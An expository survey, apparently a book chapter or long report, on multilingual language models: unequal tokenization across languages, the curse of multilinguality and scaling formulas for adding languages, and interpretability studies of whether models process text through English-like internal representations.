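Foroutan, Meister and colleagues (2025), in *Parity-Aware Byte-Pair Encoding*, changed the merge rule of a multilingual tokenizer. Before each merge, their algorithm checks a small parallel text to see which language the current vocabulary compresses least. It then merges the most frequent pair in that language's training text. If Fijian is furthest behind, the next entry goes to the most common Fijian pair, even if some English pair is a thousand times more frequent. The aim is to find a list of $K$ merges, $\mathbf{m}$,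 that makes compression in the worst-off language as good as possible:

$$\mathbf{m}^* = \underset{|\mathbf{m}|=K}{\operatorname{argmax}} \; \min_{\ell} \; \mathrm{CR}(\ell; \mathbf{m})$$

$\mathrm{CR}(\ell; \mathbf{m})$ is the compression rate of language $\ell$, the average amount of parallel text per token. The new rule changes only how the vocabulary is chosen, and the finished tokenizer encodes text in the usual way.

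Foroutan and colleagues measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for incomes. It is 0 if every language needs the same number of tokens for the same content, and approaches 1 as inequality grows. On 30 languages, the new rule cut the coefficient by 89%, from 0.064 to 0.007, with almost no change in overall compression. Token counts were already fairly equal before the change. For two languages, a coefficient of 0.064 corresponds to a token premium of about 1.3, while a premium of 3 would give 0.25.

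The method needs little parallel text. In a separate experiment, 100 sentences cut the coefficient by 67%, compared with 72% for 1,000.

A developer has to choose the vocabulary before training, because a finished model has no trained vectors for new tokens. Serval added 24,269 French tokens to Qwen3's vocabulary, but the French premium fell only from 1.56 to 1.43. Churchill and Skiena tested adding tokens to finished models in *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (2026), but they still think the best solution is to select the vocabulary carefully before training.

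### Models without a vocabulary

Byte-level models avoid the competition for vocabulary entries by reading raw bytes. The English sentence about the fish has 47 bytes and the Fijian one 43, so a byte-level model would need slightly fewer steps for Fijian. But Burmese would still need 3.51 times as many steps as English, because a byte-level model's token premium equals the byte premium. Part of the greater equality comes from making English text several times longer than it is with an ordinary tokenizer.

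Arnett and colleagues describe several attempts to reduce the byte premium. MYTE gives shorter codes to meaningful parts of words, but needs a list of those parts for each language. MAGNET learns where to group bytes in each script and combines each group before the main model processes it. Another scheme replaces the standard encoding with one that uses the same number of units for every character. This scheme cannot help when a language needs more characters, as in Serval's news text, where the French was 18% longer than the English.

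### Does uneven tokenization make models less accurate?

Unequal tokenization doesn't seem to be the main cause of poor performance in the 22 languages that Foroutan and colleagues tested. They trained models with 3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. If high token counts were a major cause of poor performance, a tokenizer that made the counts more equal should have raised scores in the languages that had needed the most tokens. But with one version of such a tokenizer, accuracy rose in 14 languages and fell in six, and almost all the changes were within the margin of error.

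The test was weak, however. In Tamil, accuracy rose from 31.3%, the score expected from guessing, to 32.3%. In Bengali, both models scored no better than chance. Small gains or losses can't be detected with models this weak. The models also used a hybrid tokenizer that chose half its merges by the old rule, and most of the 22 languages have plenty of text. The result is weak evidence about Khmer, which has a premium of 14.

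Lundin and colleagues compared tokens per word with models' exam accuracy in 16 African languages. In all 50 combinations of model and subject, accuracy was lower in languages with more tokens per word. The relationship was statistically significant in 12 of them after correction for the number of tests. In those 12, each additional token per word was associated with a drop in accuracy of 8 to 18.5 percentage points. But languages with little training text also tend to have more tokens per word, and the study could not separate the two effects.

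Two of the models in that study, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, share a tokenizer. DeepSeek-V3 scored 34.4 points lower in the African languages than in English on average. The gap was 22.9 points for DeepSeek-R1, which works through a problem before answering. The tokenizer alone therefore didn't determine the size of the gap, though it may have contributed to it. Better tokenization would make models cheaper and faster to use in under-represented languages, but would probably not bring their accuracy up to the English level on its own.

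### Are some languages harder to model?

The remaining gap could partly reflect the languages themselves. Most of the debate concerns word structure. Turkish is an agglutinative language, which means it builds words by stringing parts together. The word *arabaları* ("the cars", as the object of a verb) consists of *araba* ("car"), a plural ending and an object ending. In fusional languages such as Spanish, one ending often combines several meanings, as in *hablo* ("I speak"), where *-o* marks person, number and tense. A Turkish noun or verb can have a huge number of forms, most of which appear rarely in a model's training data.

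Early results suggested that languages with richer word forms are harder for language models. Shani and colleagues describe a 2018 comparison of 21 languages by Cotterell and others, in which models did worse in these languages. The effect largely disappeared when the researchers reduced every word to its dictionary form. Gerz and others reported similar differences across 50 languages the same year. Later studies changed the tokenization instead of the words. In 2021, Park and others found that the gap narrowed considerably when the tokenizer split words between their meaningful parts.

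Arnett and Bergen (2024), in *Why do language models perform worse for morphologically complex languages?*, confirmed the performance gap between agglutinative and fusional languages in 1,989 small models, each trained on one of 252 languages. They measured performance by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model chooses between at each step, so lower is better. Splitting words in the wrong places did not explain the gap, since tokenizers split words at the boundary between stem and ending more often in agglutinative languages (66%) than in fusional ones (53%). Agglutinative languages needed 3.5% more tokens, but token counts did not predict perplexity.

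The amount of training text seemed to matter more. In another set of models, each language received extra text in proportion to its byte premium. Average perplexity was then 143.6 for agglutinative languages and 132.6 for fusional ones, a difference that was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.077). Arnett and Bergen concluded that no language is harder to learn because of its word structure, and that the gap came from unequal amounts of data.

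*Confounding Factors in Relating Model Performance to Morphology* (Poelman, Bauwens and de Lhoneux, 2025) disputes this conclusion. The second set of models differed from the first in languages, tokenizers and vocabulary size as well as in the amount of text, so any of these could have narrowed the gap. A p-value of 0.077 also doesn't rule out a gap. Correcting for bytes may hide an effect of word structure, because a language's writing system reflects the structure of its words.

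They also object to comparing perplexity between languages at all. "Do you know how to play chess?" and "Can you play chess?" are both correct translations of the same Spanish sentence, but one may be easier for a model to predict. The translator's choice can therefore affect which language looks harder.

Poelman and colleagues suggest a reason why agglutinative languages might really be harder to model. They counted how many different tokens occur next to a given token within words, and found an average of 7.1 for Finnish and 2.1 for English. More possible continuations should make the next token harder to predict, but they have not shown that this causes the higher perplexity of agglutinative languages.

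Shani and colleagues largely agree with Arnett and Bergen. They attribute most gaps to design choices, including tokenization, uneven data, and interference between languages that share parameters. In support of this view, several gaps narrowed when researchers controlled for tokenization or the amount of text, but this does not show that the gaps would disappear. If part of the difference is intrinsic, a Turkish model would need more content than an English one to become equally good. Poelman and colleagues propose testing this with pairs of models that share a language, tokenizer and design, and differ only in whether the training text was scaled by the byte premium.

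## What happens when many languages share one model's parameters

Adding languages to a model of fixed size usually makes it slightly worse at the languages it already covers. The main exceptions are languages with little text of their own, which can gain from what the model learns from other languages. The most detailed estimate so far is that covering four times as many languages at the same quality takes about 1.4 times as many parameters and 3.8 times as much computation.

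### Transfer and interference

Through cross-lingual transfer, a model can learn from English text that people eat fish and use this to predict *ika* ("fish") after *kania na* ("eat the") in Fijian.

The opposite effect is interference, in which training on one language makes the model worse at another. The string *na* means "the" in Fijian, "on" in Polish and "in the" in Portuguese. If the tokenizer has one entry for it, all three languages share one starting vector, and training on Polish may move that vector away from what suits Fijian. Later layers can use the surrounding words to distinguish the meanings, but this takes up parameters that could serve another purpose.

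*Capacity Constraints and the Multilingual Penalty for Lexical Disambiguation* (2026) suggests that three resources may run short: vector dimensions, vocabulary entries, and attention heads, which are the parts of a layer that select relevant information from other tokens. *Speculative Decoding and the Curse of Multilinguality* (2026) adds that some parameters must remain specific to one language no matter how much the languages share, so each new language leaves less room for the others.

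### The curse of multilinguality

Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) coined the phrase "curse of multilinguality" in *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale*. They trained models of the same size on 7 to 100 languages and tested whether the models could tell if one sentence follows from another. Going from 7 to 15 languages improved the results, especially in low-resource languages. Beyond 15, performance fell in all languages. Average accuracy was 71.8% with 7 languages and 67.7% with 100.

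Making the model larger removed part of the loss. Conneau and colleagues found that a model with 30 languages matched one with 7 when they widened its vectors from 768 to 960 numbers. A model with 100 languages still fell short with vectors of 1,152 numbers. They attributed this to the vocabulary, which stayed at 150,000 entries and so had fewer for each language.

Chang, Arnett and colleagues (2023), in *When Is Multilinguality a Curse?*, measured both effects in over 10,000 small models covering 252 languages. For each target language, they trained some models on that language alone and others on that language plus ten others. They estimated how much text in the target language alone would have produced the same result as the mixture. For languages with little text, adding the other languages helped as much as adding up to 33% more text in the target language. For some languages with a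 lot of text, it hurt as much as removing over 85% of that text. Each target language kept the same tokenizer throughout, so worse tokenization cannot explain the damage.

Very large amounts of added text also began to hurt the languages with little text. But none of these models had more than 45 million parameters, so they probably ran out of capacity much sooner than a modern model would.

### A formula for the cost of adding languages

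Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, carried out 774 training runs with models from 10 million to 8 billion parameters. To measure the curse, they trained models of different sizes on mixtures of 4 to 50 languages, giving every language in a mixture the same number of tokens. They then fitted a formula for the loss in each language:

$$L(K, N, D) = L_\infty + A\,\frac{K^{\phi}}{N^{\alpha}} + B\,\frac{K^{\psi}}{D^{\beta}}$$

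$K$ is the number of languages, $N$ the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens in the language under test. $L_\infty$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The middle term is the loss due to limited model size, and the last term is the loss due to limited data. The other letters are constants estimated from the runs. With one language, $K$ drops out and the formula becomes the standard one for single-language models.

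The exponent $\phi$, estimated at 0.11, measures how much sharing a model reduces the capacity available to each language. Quadrupling the number of languages therefore multiplies the middle term by $4^{0.11}$, an increase of about 16%. The exponent $\psi$ measures how the other languages affect the amount of data each one needs. Its value is −0.04, so the same change multiplies the last term by $4^{-0.04}$, a decrease of about 5%. The negative sign means that, on average, sharing a model reduces the data each language needs.

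The calculation assumes that each language keeps all its data. If the total stays fixed instead, each language gets only a quarter as many tokens, which hurts it more than transfer helps. In Longpre and colleagues' runs, the loss rose steadily with the number of languages. Adding parameters and adding data both reduced the damage, but adding parameters helped more.

### Four times as many languages

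To quadruple the number of languages without raising the loss in any of them, a developer has to offset the 16% increase in the middle term with a larger model. The model has to grow by more than 16%, because each added parameter reduces the loss by less than the one before. The solution that uses the least compute multiplies the number of parameters by $4^{\phi/\alpha}$ and the data per language by $4^{\psi/\beta}$. The example in the last two columns is invented.

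| | Change | With 10 languages | With 40 languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | × 1.4 | 2 billion | 2.8 billion |
| Tokens per language | × 0.685 | 10 billion | 6.85 billion |
| Tokens in total | × 2.74 | 100 billion | 274 billion |
| Training compute | × 3.84 | | |

Because of transfer, the model needs 32% less text per language. With four times as many languages, the total amount of text still grows by a factor of 4 × 0.685 = 2.74. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so with 1.4 times as many parameters, it grows by a factor of 1.4 × 2.74 = 3.84.

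The developer could instead train four separate models of the original size, each for a different set of ten languages. This would take four times the original compute, so the shared model uses only about 4% less compute in training. It also uses about 40% more compute to run, because every token passes through a larger model. The main advantage of sharing is therefore that each language needs less text, which matters most for languages with little text available.

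### Which languages help each other

The formula treats all languages alike, but some combinations work much better than others. To compare them, Longpre and colleagues trained models with 2 billion parameters on either one language or an equal mixture of two. The transfer score from a source language $s$ to a target language $t$ is

$$\text{score}_{s \to t} = \frac{2d - d_{\text{bi}}}{d}$$

where $d$ is 42 billion tokens of the target language, and $d_{\text{bi}}$ is the number of tokens that the bilingual model needs to reach the same loss as a model trained on those 42 billion. Half of the bilingual model's tokens are in the target language. If it needs 84 billion tokens in total, it has used exactly as much target-language text as the other model, and the score is 0. A positive score means the source language helped.

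Language pairs with the same script averaged −0.23, and pairs with different scripts averaged −0.39. At −0.39, the bilingual model needed about 20% more text in the target language than a model trained on that language alone. At −0.23, it needed about 12% more. A shared script therefore reduced interference on average but did not produce a net benefit. Belonging to the same language family also raised the score, but by less. Transfer was clearly positive between some close relatives, such as Spanish, Catalan and Portuguese, or Indonesian and Malay.

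English was among the five best source languages for 19 of 30 target languages, followed by French with 16, Spanish with 13 and Hebrew with 11. Neither script nor language family explains Hebrew's rank. How much one language helped another did not predict how much it was helped in return, with a correlation of −0.11 across all pairs. The exceptions were related languages with the same script, such as Russian and Ukrainian, which helped each other by similar amounts.

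Most of these scores are estimates. Longpre and colleagues measured only about 80 pairs directly, all among ten widely spoken languages. For the rest, they trained a multilingual model further on one language at a time, recorded how its loss changed in the others, and used a statistical model to convert these changes into transfer scores. The statistical model explained 85% of the variation in the measured pairs, but it was fitted without any measured pairs from low-resource languages. The strongly negative scores for Pashto, for example, are therefore less certain than those for French.

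Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ShapleyLaw*, found a similar pattern with a different method. They trained two models with 684 million parameters, each on 50% Chinese text. The rest was nearly all Spanish for one model and nearly all Japanese for the other. The model trained with Japanese had a clearly lower loss in Chinese, although neither Japanese nor Spanish is related to Chinese. Cao and colleagues attribute this to the vocabulary that Chinese and Japanese share. They also estimated how much each language contributes to every other and found the same asymmetry as in *ATLAS*. The pattern was almost identical in models with 50 million and 243 million parameters.

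It is less clear why a shared script helps. Longpre and colleagues think the main reason is that languages with the same script can share vocabulary entries. If so, the advantage should disappear in a model without a vocabulary. *Scaling Multilingual Pretraining of Pixel Language Models* (2026) tested models that read text as images. Adding languages in a shared script hurt the original languages about as much as adding languages in new scripts, which supports this explanation. But Chang and colleagues found that, for low-resource languages, similar grammar mattered most and shared vocabulary added little. Their models were far smaller, and related languages often share grammar, script and vocabulary, which makes the effects hard to separate.

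### Four hundred languages and almost no loss in English

*Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues, 2025) found almost no curse of multilinguality. In this project, which was separate from the tokenizer experiments described earlier, the researchers trained models with 3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 40% of them English. The other 60 billion came from the 25, 50, 100, 200 or 400 largest other languages in FineWeb2, depending on the model.

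Natural sampling gives each language a share of the 60 billion tokens proportional to how much text it has. Temperature sampling makes the shares more equal, so small languages get more and large ones less. The table shows the English loss under each method and how many tokens went to the 25 largest languages other than English.

| Languages besides English | Natural: tokens for the top 25 (billions) | Natural: English loss | Temperature: tokens for the top 25 (billions) | Temperature: English loss |
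|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 60.1 | 2.678 | 60.1 | 2.675 |
| 50 | 55.8 | 2.678 | 40.2 | 2.681 |
| 100 | 55.1 | 2.682 | 30.5 | 2.687 |
| 200 | 55.0 | 2.680 | 25.3 | 2.696 |
| 400 | 55.0 | 2.678 | 22.1 | 2.707 |

With natural sampling, the English loss was the same with 400 languages as with 25. The average score on English test questions fell from 50.1% to 49.6%, well within the margin of error. With temperature sampling, the English loss rose by 0.032, meaning the model gave the correct next token about 3% less probability on average.

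The stability under natural sampling is not very surprising, because going from 200 to 400 languages added very little text. The 200 smallest languages in the 400-language model together had about 10 million tokens, or roughly 50,000 each, while the 25 largest together had 55 billion.

Temperature sampling, the stronger test, gave the same 200 languages about 7.6 billion tokens, and loss on the languages already present rose by up to about 0.1. Much of this rise came from training on less text in the large languages to make room for the small ones. The rise was smaller when Foroutan and colleagues kept the amount of text in the existing languages constant from one model to the next.

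The cause of the remaining damage is uncertain. Foroutan and colleagues blame noisy text in the smallest languages, but they did not vary text quality separately. English may also have lost helpful transfer from German and French, whose shares shrank. Loss also doesn't capture all the differences between the models. With 25 languages, the two sampling methods gave almost the same English loss, but the models scored 43.2% on English test questions with temperature sampling and 50.1% with natural sampling.

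### How far the two studies agree

The two studies seem to disagree about whether the curse exists, but they measured different things:

| | Longpre and colleagues | Foroutan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Division of text | equal shares for all languages | 40% English, the rest unequal |
| Number of languages | 4 to 50, compared with one | 25 to 400 |
| Main result | loss across languages | loss in English |
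| Largest model | 8 billion parameters | 3 billion parameters |

When every language gets an equal share of the training data, each new language takes up a full share of the model's capacity. Under natural sampling, where a language's share depends on how much text it has, a new language with 50,000 tokens takes up almost none. The number of languages is therefore not comparable between the two studies, and the *ATLAS* formula does not directly apply to the one that used natural sampling.

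The studies also start from different numbers of languages. The *ATLAS* formula predicts that the capacity term grows by about 42% from one language to 25, and by a further 36% from 25 to 400, although 400 is far beyond the range the formula was fitted to. Foroutan and colleagues began this experiment with 25 languages besides English, so it does not measure how much English had already lost to sharing a model.

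English also made up a much larger share of the training data in that study, at 40%, than in the mixture of about 420 languages that Longpre and colleagues used, where it made up only 5%. They found that training on this mixture made learning less efficient than training on one language, and that the loss was largest for English. Both results are consistent with the idea that a language loses little from sharing a model if the training data still includes plenty of its text, though the results with temperature sampling suggest that it can still lose something.

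Bafna, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure*, tested how much such design choices matter. They trained small models on up to 100 languages, with either fixed or growing compute and either equal or realistic shares of text, and evaluated either all the languages or a fixed group of ten large ones. The quality of the models' vectors declined consistently in four of the eight combinations. In the other four, the evaluated languages had mostly kept a lot of text. One stable combination used growing compute, realistic shares and the fixed group of large languages, which resembles the situation of English when a developer adds small languages to a model.

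Bafna and colleagues also proved that the number of dimensions in a model's vectors need not seriously limit how many languages it can represent. Their proof builds each vector from two parts, one for the concept and one for the language. *Ika* and "fish" share a concept part, while *ika* and *mataka* share a language part. Adding a language therefore requires only one new language part. The number of language parts that fit grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so the number of dimensions needed grows only logarithmically with the number of languages. Thirty extra dimensions are enough for 7,000 languages, and large models have thousands of dimensions.

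The proof shows that a good arrangement of vectors exists, but not that training will produce it. It assumes that all languages express the same set of concepts. It covers only the space needed to store the vectors, not the parameters needed to compute them from text, so it doesn't contradict the capacity penalty in *ATLAS*.

### Very large models and very small languages

Neither study shows how strong interference is in the largest current models. Foroutan and colleagues acknowledge that their models are far smaller than the leading ones. In *ATLAS*, language pairs that interfered in small models interfered less in larger ones. The trend may continue beyond 8 billion parameters, but the runs cannot show whether interference ever disappears.

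Results from later stages of training support this. *English is Not All You Need* (2026) further trained finished models on maths problems and on calling other software, varying the number of languages. Adding languages generally helped or did no harm, except in the smallest model, which had 0.6 billion parameters. Low-resource languages gained most. Limited capacity may also partly explain why Anthropic's weaker models lose more performance in Yoruba than its strongest one does, although the models could differ in training as well as size.

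There is even less evidence on the smallest languages. A language without enough text can't have an equal share of the training data unless the developer repeats its text many times, and the formula for adding languages doesn't account for repetition. Swahili, Yoruba and Samoan appear only in the 50-language mixture, and Fijian is in none of the mixtures used to fit the formula. Fijian appears in the mixture of about 420 languages, where it made up 0.007% of a trillion tokens, or about 70 million.

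Foroutan and colleagues included more small languages but did not report separate results for the smallest. Their averages cover the largest 25, 50, 100 or 200 languages, so every average includes the large languages.

Adding more languages is also unlikely to make up for a severe shortage of text. In the *ATLAS* formula, training on four times as many languages reduces the text each one needs by 32%, and reducing it to a tenth would take more than 4,000 times as many. A close relative with plenty of text could help much more than this average over all kinds of languages, but some shortages are far greater than tenfold. Fijian's share of the web is hundreds of thousands of times smaller than that of English.

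## The internal representation that languages share

Training on English can help a model with Fijian only if the model processes the two languages in partly the same way. Researchers have found such shared processing in the middle layers of many models. In several of these models, the shared representation is closer to English than to other languages, but a shared representation also forms in a small model trained without any English.

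### Three stages

A common account divides a multilingual model into three blocks of layers. The early layers process the forms of the input language, for example by joining the pieces of *mataka* into one word. In the middle layers, *mataka* and "morning" have similar vectors, and the model predicts what should come next. The late layers turn the result into words of a particular language.

*Copy First, Translate Later* (2026) credits this account to Zhao and others (2024) and supports it with tests of how a 24-layer multilingual language model translates words. Versions of the same word in different languages remained candidates for the output until the top eight layers, where the version in the correct language became the leading candidate.

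The middle layers still contain information about which language the text is in. Martins and Dunn (2026), in *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, trained a classifier to recognise about 200 languages from the sentence vectors at each layer of Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta. Its average F1 score was 0.91 at the first layer and never fell below 0.88. This is compatible with languages sharing a representation of meaning, because one vector can encode both a concept and a language, as in the proof by Bafna and colleagues.

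### The logit lens

A model normally compares a token's vector with the vocabulary only after the last layer. But the vectors have the same length at every layer, so researchers can make the comparison earlier and see which token the model would produce if it stopped there. This method is called the logit lens.

Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, applied it to Llama 2, whose training text was about 90% English and 0.13% Chinese. One of their prompts listed four French words with their Chinese translations, followed by the French word *fleur* ("flower") without one. Llama 2 correctly continued with the Chinese character 花. In the middle layers, however, the lens showed the English word "flower", although the prompt contained no English. In the largest version of the model, translation into Chinese went through three phases:

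| Layers | What the logit lens shows |
|---|---|
| 1–40 | almost random tokens |
| 41–70 | the correct word, mostly in English |
| 71–80 | the correct word in Chinese |

Wendler and colleagues proposed that the middle layers of Llama 2 represent concepts, rather than translating everything into English. They suggested that these concepts lie closer to English words because the model saw so much English in training. On this view, the vector for the concept of a flower is closer to "flower" than to 花 but is neither word. They proposed this because the lens detects only the part of a vector that resembles vocabulary entries, and this part was small in the middle layers. The rest can carry context or the target language for later layers to use.

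The tokenizer may affect how strong the English signal is. When the task was to repeat a word, English appeared before the target language in most cases, but Chinese appeared at the same time as English. All the Chinese test words were single tokens, compared with 13% of the Russian ones. Wendler and colleagues suggest that the detour through English is weaker when a language has its own tokens for whole words.

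### Do models "think in English"?

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) took a stronger position in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*. They had four models write sentences in several languages and used the logit lens to check whether the English equivalent of each word appeared in the models' intermediate layers. When Llama 3.1 wrote about a boat in French, the English words "water", "lake" and "sun" appeared before *eau*, *lac* and *soleil*. English equivalents did not appear before grammatical words such as *du* and *le*.

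How often this happened depended on the model. In Mandarin, the share of words that passed through English was 71% for Gemma 2, 69% for Mixtral, 55% for Llama 3.1 and 41% for Aya 23. The share falls as the number of training languages listed by Schut and colleagues rises, from 1 for Gemma 2 to 23 for Aya 23. The models also differ in size and design, so the number of languages may not be the only cause.

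Schut and colleagues then tried to steer the models towards topics such as animals. They took a model's vectors for sentences about animals, subtracted its vectors for other sentences, and added the difference to its hidden representations while it was writing. Differences computed from English sentences worked best, even when the output was in another language. If the middle layers were neutral between languages, the source language should not have mattered. But the models may have learned more precise vectors for topics expressed in English, which would give the same result.

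Even when the lens shows English words, they may not follow English word order. *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) examined how models translate noun-adjective phrases. In Llama 3 and Aya Expanse, English words appeared in the middle layers but were already in the target language's word order. In a translation of "black cat" into French (*chat noir*), for example, "cat" would appear before "black". A third model, mGPT, showed no English in its middle layers.

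### Different probes give different answers

The English signal could also come partly from the method. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) applied three probes to the same hidden representations to see which language each one detected.

| Probe | How it works | What it can detect | What it can miss or distort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | compares a vector directly with the vocabulary | words the model could already output | anything that does not resemble a vocabulary entry; results in early layers may be meaningless |
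| Tuned lens | first converts the vector, using a formula trained to predict the final layer | the output the model is heading towards | a detour through English, because the formula is trained to match the final output |
| Cluster probe | compares the vector with typical vectors for each language at the same layer | which language's text the vector most resembles | which words the model could output; it may also react to script or subject instead of language |

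In the later layers, the logit lens detected the most English, while the other two probes mostly detected the task languages. This difference between probes was largest in models with moderate multilingual ability, such as Llama 3.1. In Apertus, the most multilingual model tested, the logit lens and the cluster probe both detected little English.

No independent evidence shows which language, if any, a model uses internally, so Bayazit and colleagues could not determine which probe is right. The English signal is unlikely to be purely an artefact, because the same lens found more English in Llama 2 than in Apertus. But "thinking in English" can mean that English words are the easiest to read from a vector or that the vector resembles the vectors for English text, and the two often don't occur together. The study tested models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and included no very low-resource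 languages.

### Swapping vectors between prompts

A probe can show that a vector contains information, but not that the model uses it. Activation patching tests whether the model uses it by copying a vector from the model's run on one prompt into its run on another and observing how the output changes.

Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, used it on Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers. They looked for sentences that the model translated well in one pair of languages and badly in another, such as Hindi to English and Kashmiri to English. They then replaced the last vector of the failing prompt with the corresponding vector from the successful one, at one layer at a time. The effect depended on the layer:

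- **Layers 15–16:** A vector from a prompt that asked for English switched the output to English. A vector from a prompt about a different sentence worked just as well, so the signal did not depend on content.
- **Layer 17:** The vector began to carry content. On reading questions that the model had answered correctly in one language but not in another, accuracy rose from 22% with a vector from layer 16 to 71% with one from layer 17. With a vector from a different question, it stayed at 26%, about what guessing would give.
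- **Layer 24:** Only around this layer did the model settle on a specific language other than English. When the possible output languages were closely related, replacing the last vector did not change which one the model chose.

Two other models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, showed the same order at different layers. English therefore seems to act as a default output language, separate from the content. The swaps also show that a model can use content from one language in another. Many of the wrong answers probably arose at or before layer 17, since the later layers could produce the right answer when given a better vector. Qian and Scherrer replaced only the last vector of each prompt, so they could have missed information stored at earlier words.

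### Training models with and without English

These studies used existing models, so the researchers could not vary the amount of English in training. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained their own models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. For four models with 12 layers and 178 million parameters, the training data was 90%, 70%, 50% or 20% English, with the rest divided equally among the other languages. A fifth model was trained on equal shares of the other four languages and no English. They also trained four smaller models, with 4 layers and 68.5 million parameters, on translated short stories.

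In the 90% mixture, each language other than English had only about 89 million of the 3.55 billion training tokens, so the experiment included a severe shortage of text in those languages.

The individual numbers in a vector are hard to interpret because each contributes to many computations, so Harrasse and colleagues used cross-layer transcoders to see what the models were doing. A transcoder is a second network that learns to imitate part of the model using a large set of units called features, here about 24,600 per layer. It is trained to use as few features as possible at a time, so each tends to respond to something recognisable, such as words about sport or text in Arabic. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature at one layer can contribute directly to all later layers, which makes it easier to trace how the model got from the prompt to its prediction.

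They then measured how multilingual each feature was:

$$H(f) = -\frac{1}{\log 5}\sum_{\ell=1}^{5} p_\ell(f)\,\log p_\ell(f)$$

Here $p_\ell(f)$ is the share of language $\ell$ among the text samples that activate feature $f$, after giving each language the same number of samples. A feature scores 1 if it is equally active in all five languages, 0.43 if it is equally active in French and German but inactive in the other three, and 0 if it is active only in Arabic.

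In all the 12-layer models, the average score was low in the early layers, high in the middle and lower again towards the end. The model without English had the same pattern, with a peak at layers 5 and 6. A shared middle space therefore doesn't require English, or even a dominant language. The 4-layer models didn't show this pattern, which suggests that a model needs a certain depth to develop it.

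A high score shows that a feature is active in several languages, but not that it has the same function in each. For example, a feature that responds to commas could score 1. Harrasse and colleagues therefore also traced individual predictions. When completing "Winter, spring, summer, and autumn are the four", the models used multilingual groups of features in the middle layers in all five languages. Predictions of prepositions and articles relied mostly on features specific to one language, which fits Schut and colleagues' finding that grammatical words rarely pass through English.

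It is less clear how strongly English shapes the shared space. Harrasse and colleagues report that the overlap between features specific to English and features specific to other languages rose from 77% to 84% as the English share of the training data grew. But they count a feature as specific to a language only if at least half the samples that activate it are in that language. Almost no feature can meet this condition for two languages at once, so it is uncertain what the percentages measure.

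### Why prompts in other languages still fail

Although the languages shared the middle layers, even the model whose training data was 20% each language did better in English. To find out what the other languages lacked, Harrasse and colleagues trained copies of the model further on Arabic, German or Chinese and checked which features changed.

The largest changes were in the late layers, where features that lead to words in the target language became stronger. This suggests they had been too weak before. When the researchers switched off such features for one language and added those for another, words in the second language became more likely, but getting exactly the right word usually took further adjustments.

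Some failures began in the middle layers. One prompt asked for the opposite of "men". In English, the prompt activated a group of features related to men and women, which led the model to answer "women". Another group made the model more likely to repeat "men". In Arabic, the first group was missing from the model trained on 90% English data but present in the models trained on 50% or less. When the researchers strengthened the first group and weakened the second, the model gave the correct Arabic answer.

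The tokenizer split many Arabic words into meaningless pieces, so the first few layers had to put words back together before the model could process their meaning, and the features needed for the answer received a weaker signal. The word for "the radar", for example, became *al-r*, *ad* and *ar*. Arabic needed 1.97 tokens per word and English 1.53, although the tokenizer's training data contained equal amounts of both. Arnett and Bergen found no such harm from badly split words, but they compared models trained on one language each. Split words may matter more when a model relies on features shared with English.

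The adjustments show that strengthening features can correct an answer, but they don't show how many errors weak features cause. Harrasse and colleagues grouped the features by hand and tried strengths from 1 to 30 until they found one that worked. Their detailed analysis covers about 40 examples in models far smaller than those in everyday use. All five languages have plenty of text online, so an actual low-resource language could have additional problems, such as noisy data.

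### English patterns in other languages

English can also influence which phrasing a model prefers. The French for "I play the cello" is *Je joue du violoncelle*, literally "I play of the cello". A model that follows the English pattern might prefer the incorrect *Je joue le violoncelle*. In *I play of the cello*, Nakai, Hsu and colleagues (2026) built a test called CALQUE from 5,583 pairs, each containing a natural sentence and a version that copies another language's pattern. A model fails a pair if it gives the copied version a higher probability, after a correction for sentence length and word frequency.

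They tested 39 models in seven languages. The table shows failure rates in per cent for four of them. Choosing at random would give 50%.

| Language | Gemma 4 31B | Apertus 70B | EuroLLM 22B | Swallow 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 5.1 | 7.5 | 6.4 | 6.2 |
| French | 18.7 | 16.1 | 21.8 | 28.9 |
| Chinese | 36.5 | 45.0 | 39.6 | 54.4 |
| German | 37.8 | 34.0 | 45.9 | 66.2 |
| Swedish | 43.0 | 42.3 | 43.9 | 50.7 |
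| Japanese | 45.9 | 49.9 | 51.1 | 37.8 |
| Portuguese | 57.4 | 61.0 | 59.6 | 72.6 |

In Portuguese, all four models preferred the English pattern more often than not. Every English-centred model failed on *Eu lavei o rosto*, literally "I washed the face", preferring *Eu lavei meu rosto*, which uses "my" as English does. Larger models did little better than smaller ones. Swallow, an English-centred model trained further on Japanese, had the lowest failure rate in Japanese of all 39 models but did badly in Portuguese and German.

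The gap between English and the other languages is partly due to the sentences used. "The water feels itself cold", which copies German, is plainly wrong in English, while many of the Portuguese sentences that copy English are just less natural. But English still came out ahead when Nakai and colleagues used only pairs in which native speakers strongly preferred the natural version.

A separate test, done only in Japanese, avoids the comparison between languages. It measured how clearly models distinguished natural Japanese sentences from versions that imitated English or one of five other languages. The models distinguished the English version least clearly, which points to a specific influence of English. This influence could come from an English-leaning middle space, but much text on the web is translated from English, and a model may have learned these patterns directly from Japanese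 or Portuguese translations. Nakai and colleagues did not separate the two explanations.

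## How clearly a model marks which language it is reading

A model that handles several languages in a shared space in its middle layers still has to keep track of which one it is reading. For widely spoken languages, a simple classifier can usually identify the language from a single vector at almost any layer. It is much less certain that the mix of training text determines how distinctly a model marks each language, because the main evidence is a measure that may only reflect how many Chinese tokens the vocabulary contains.

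### Linear probes and language directions

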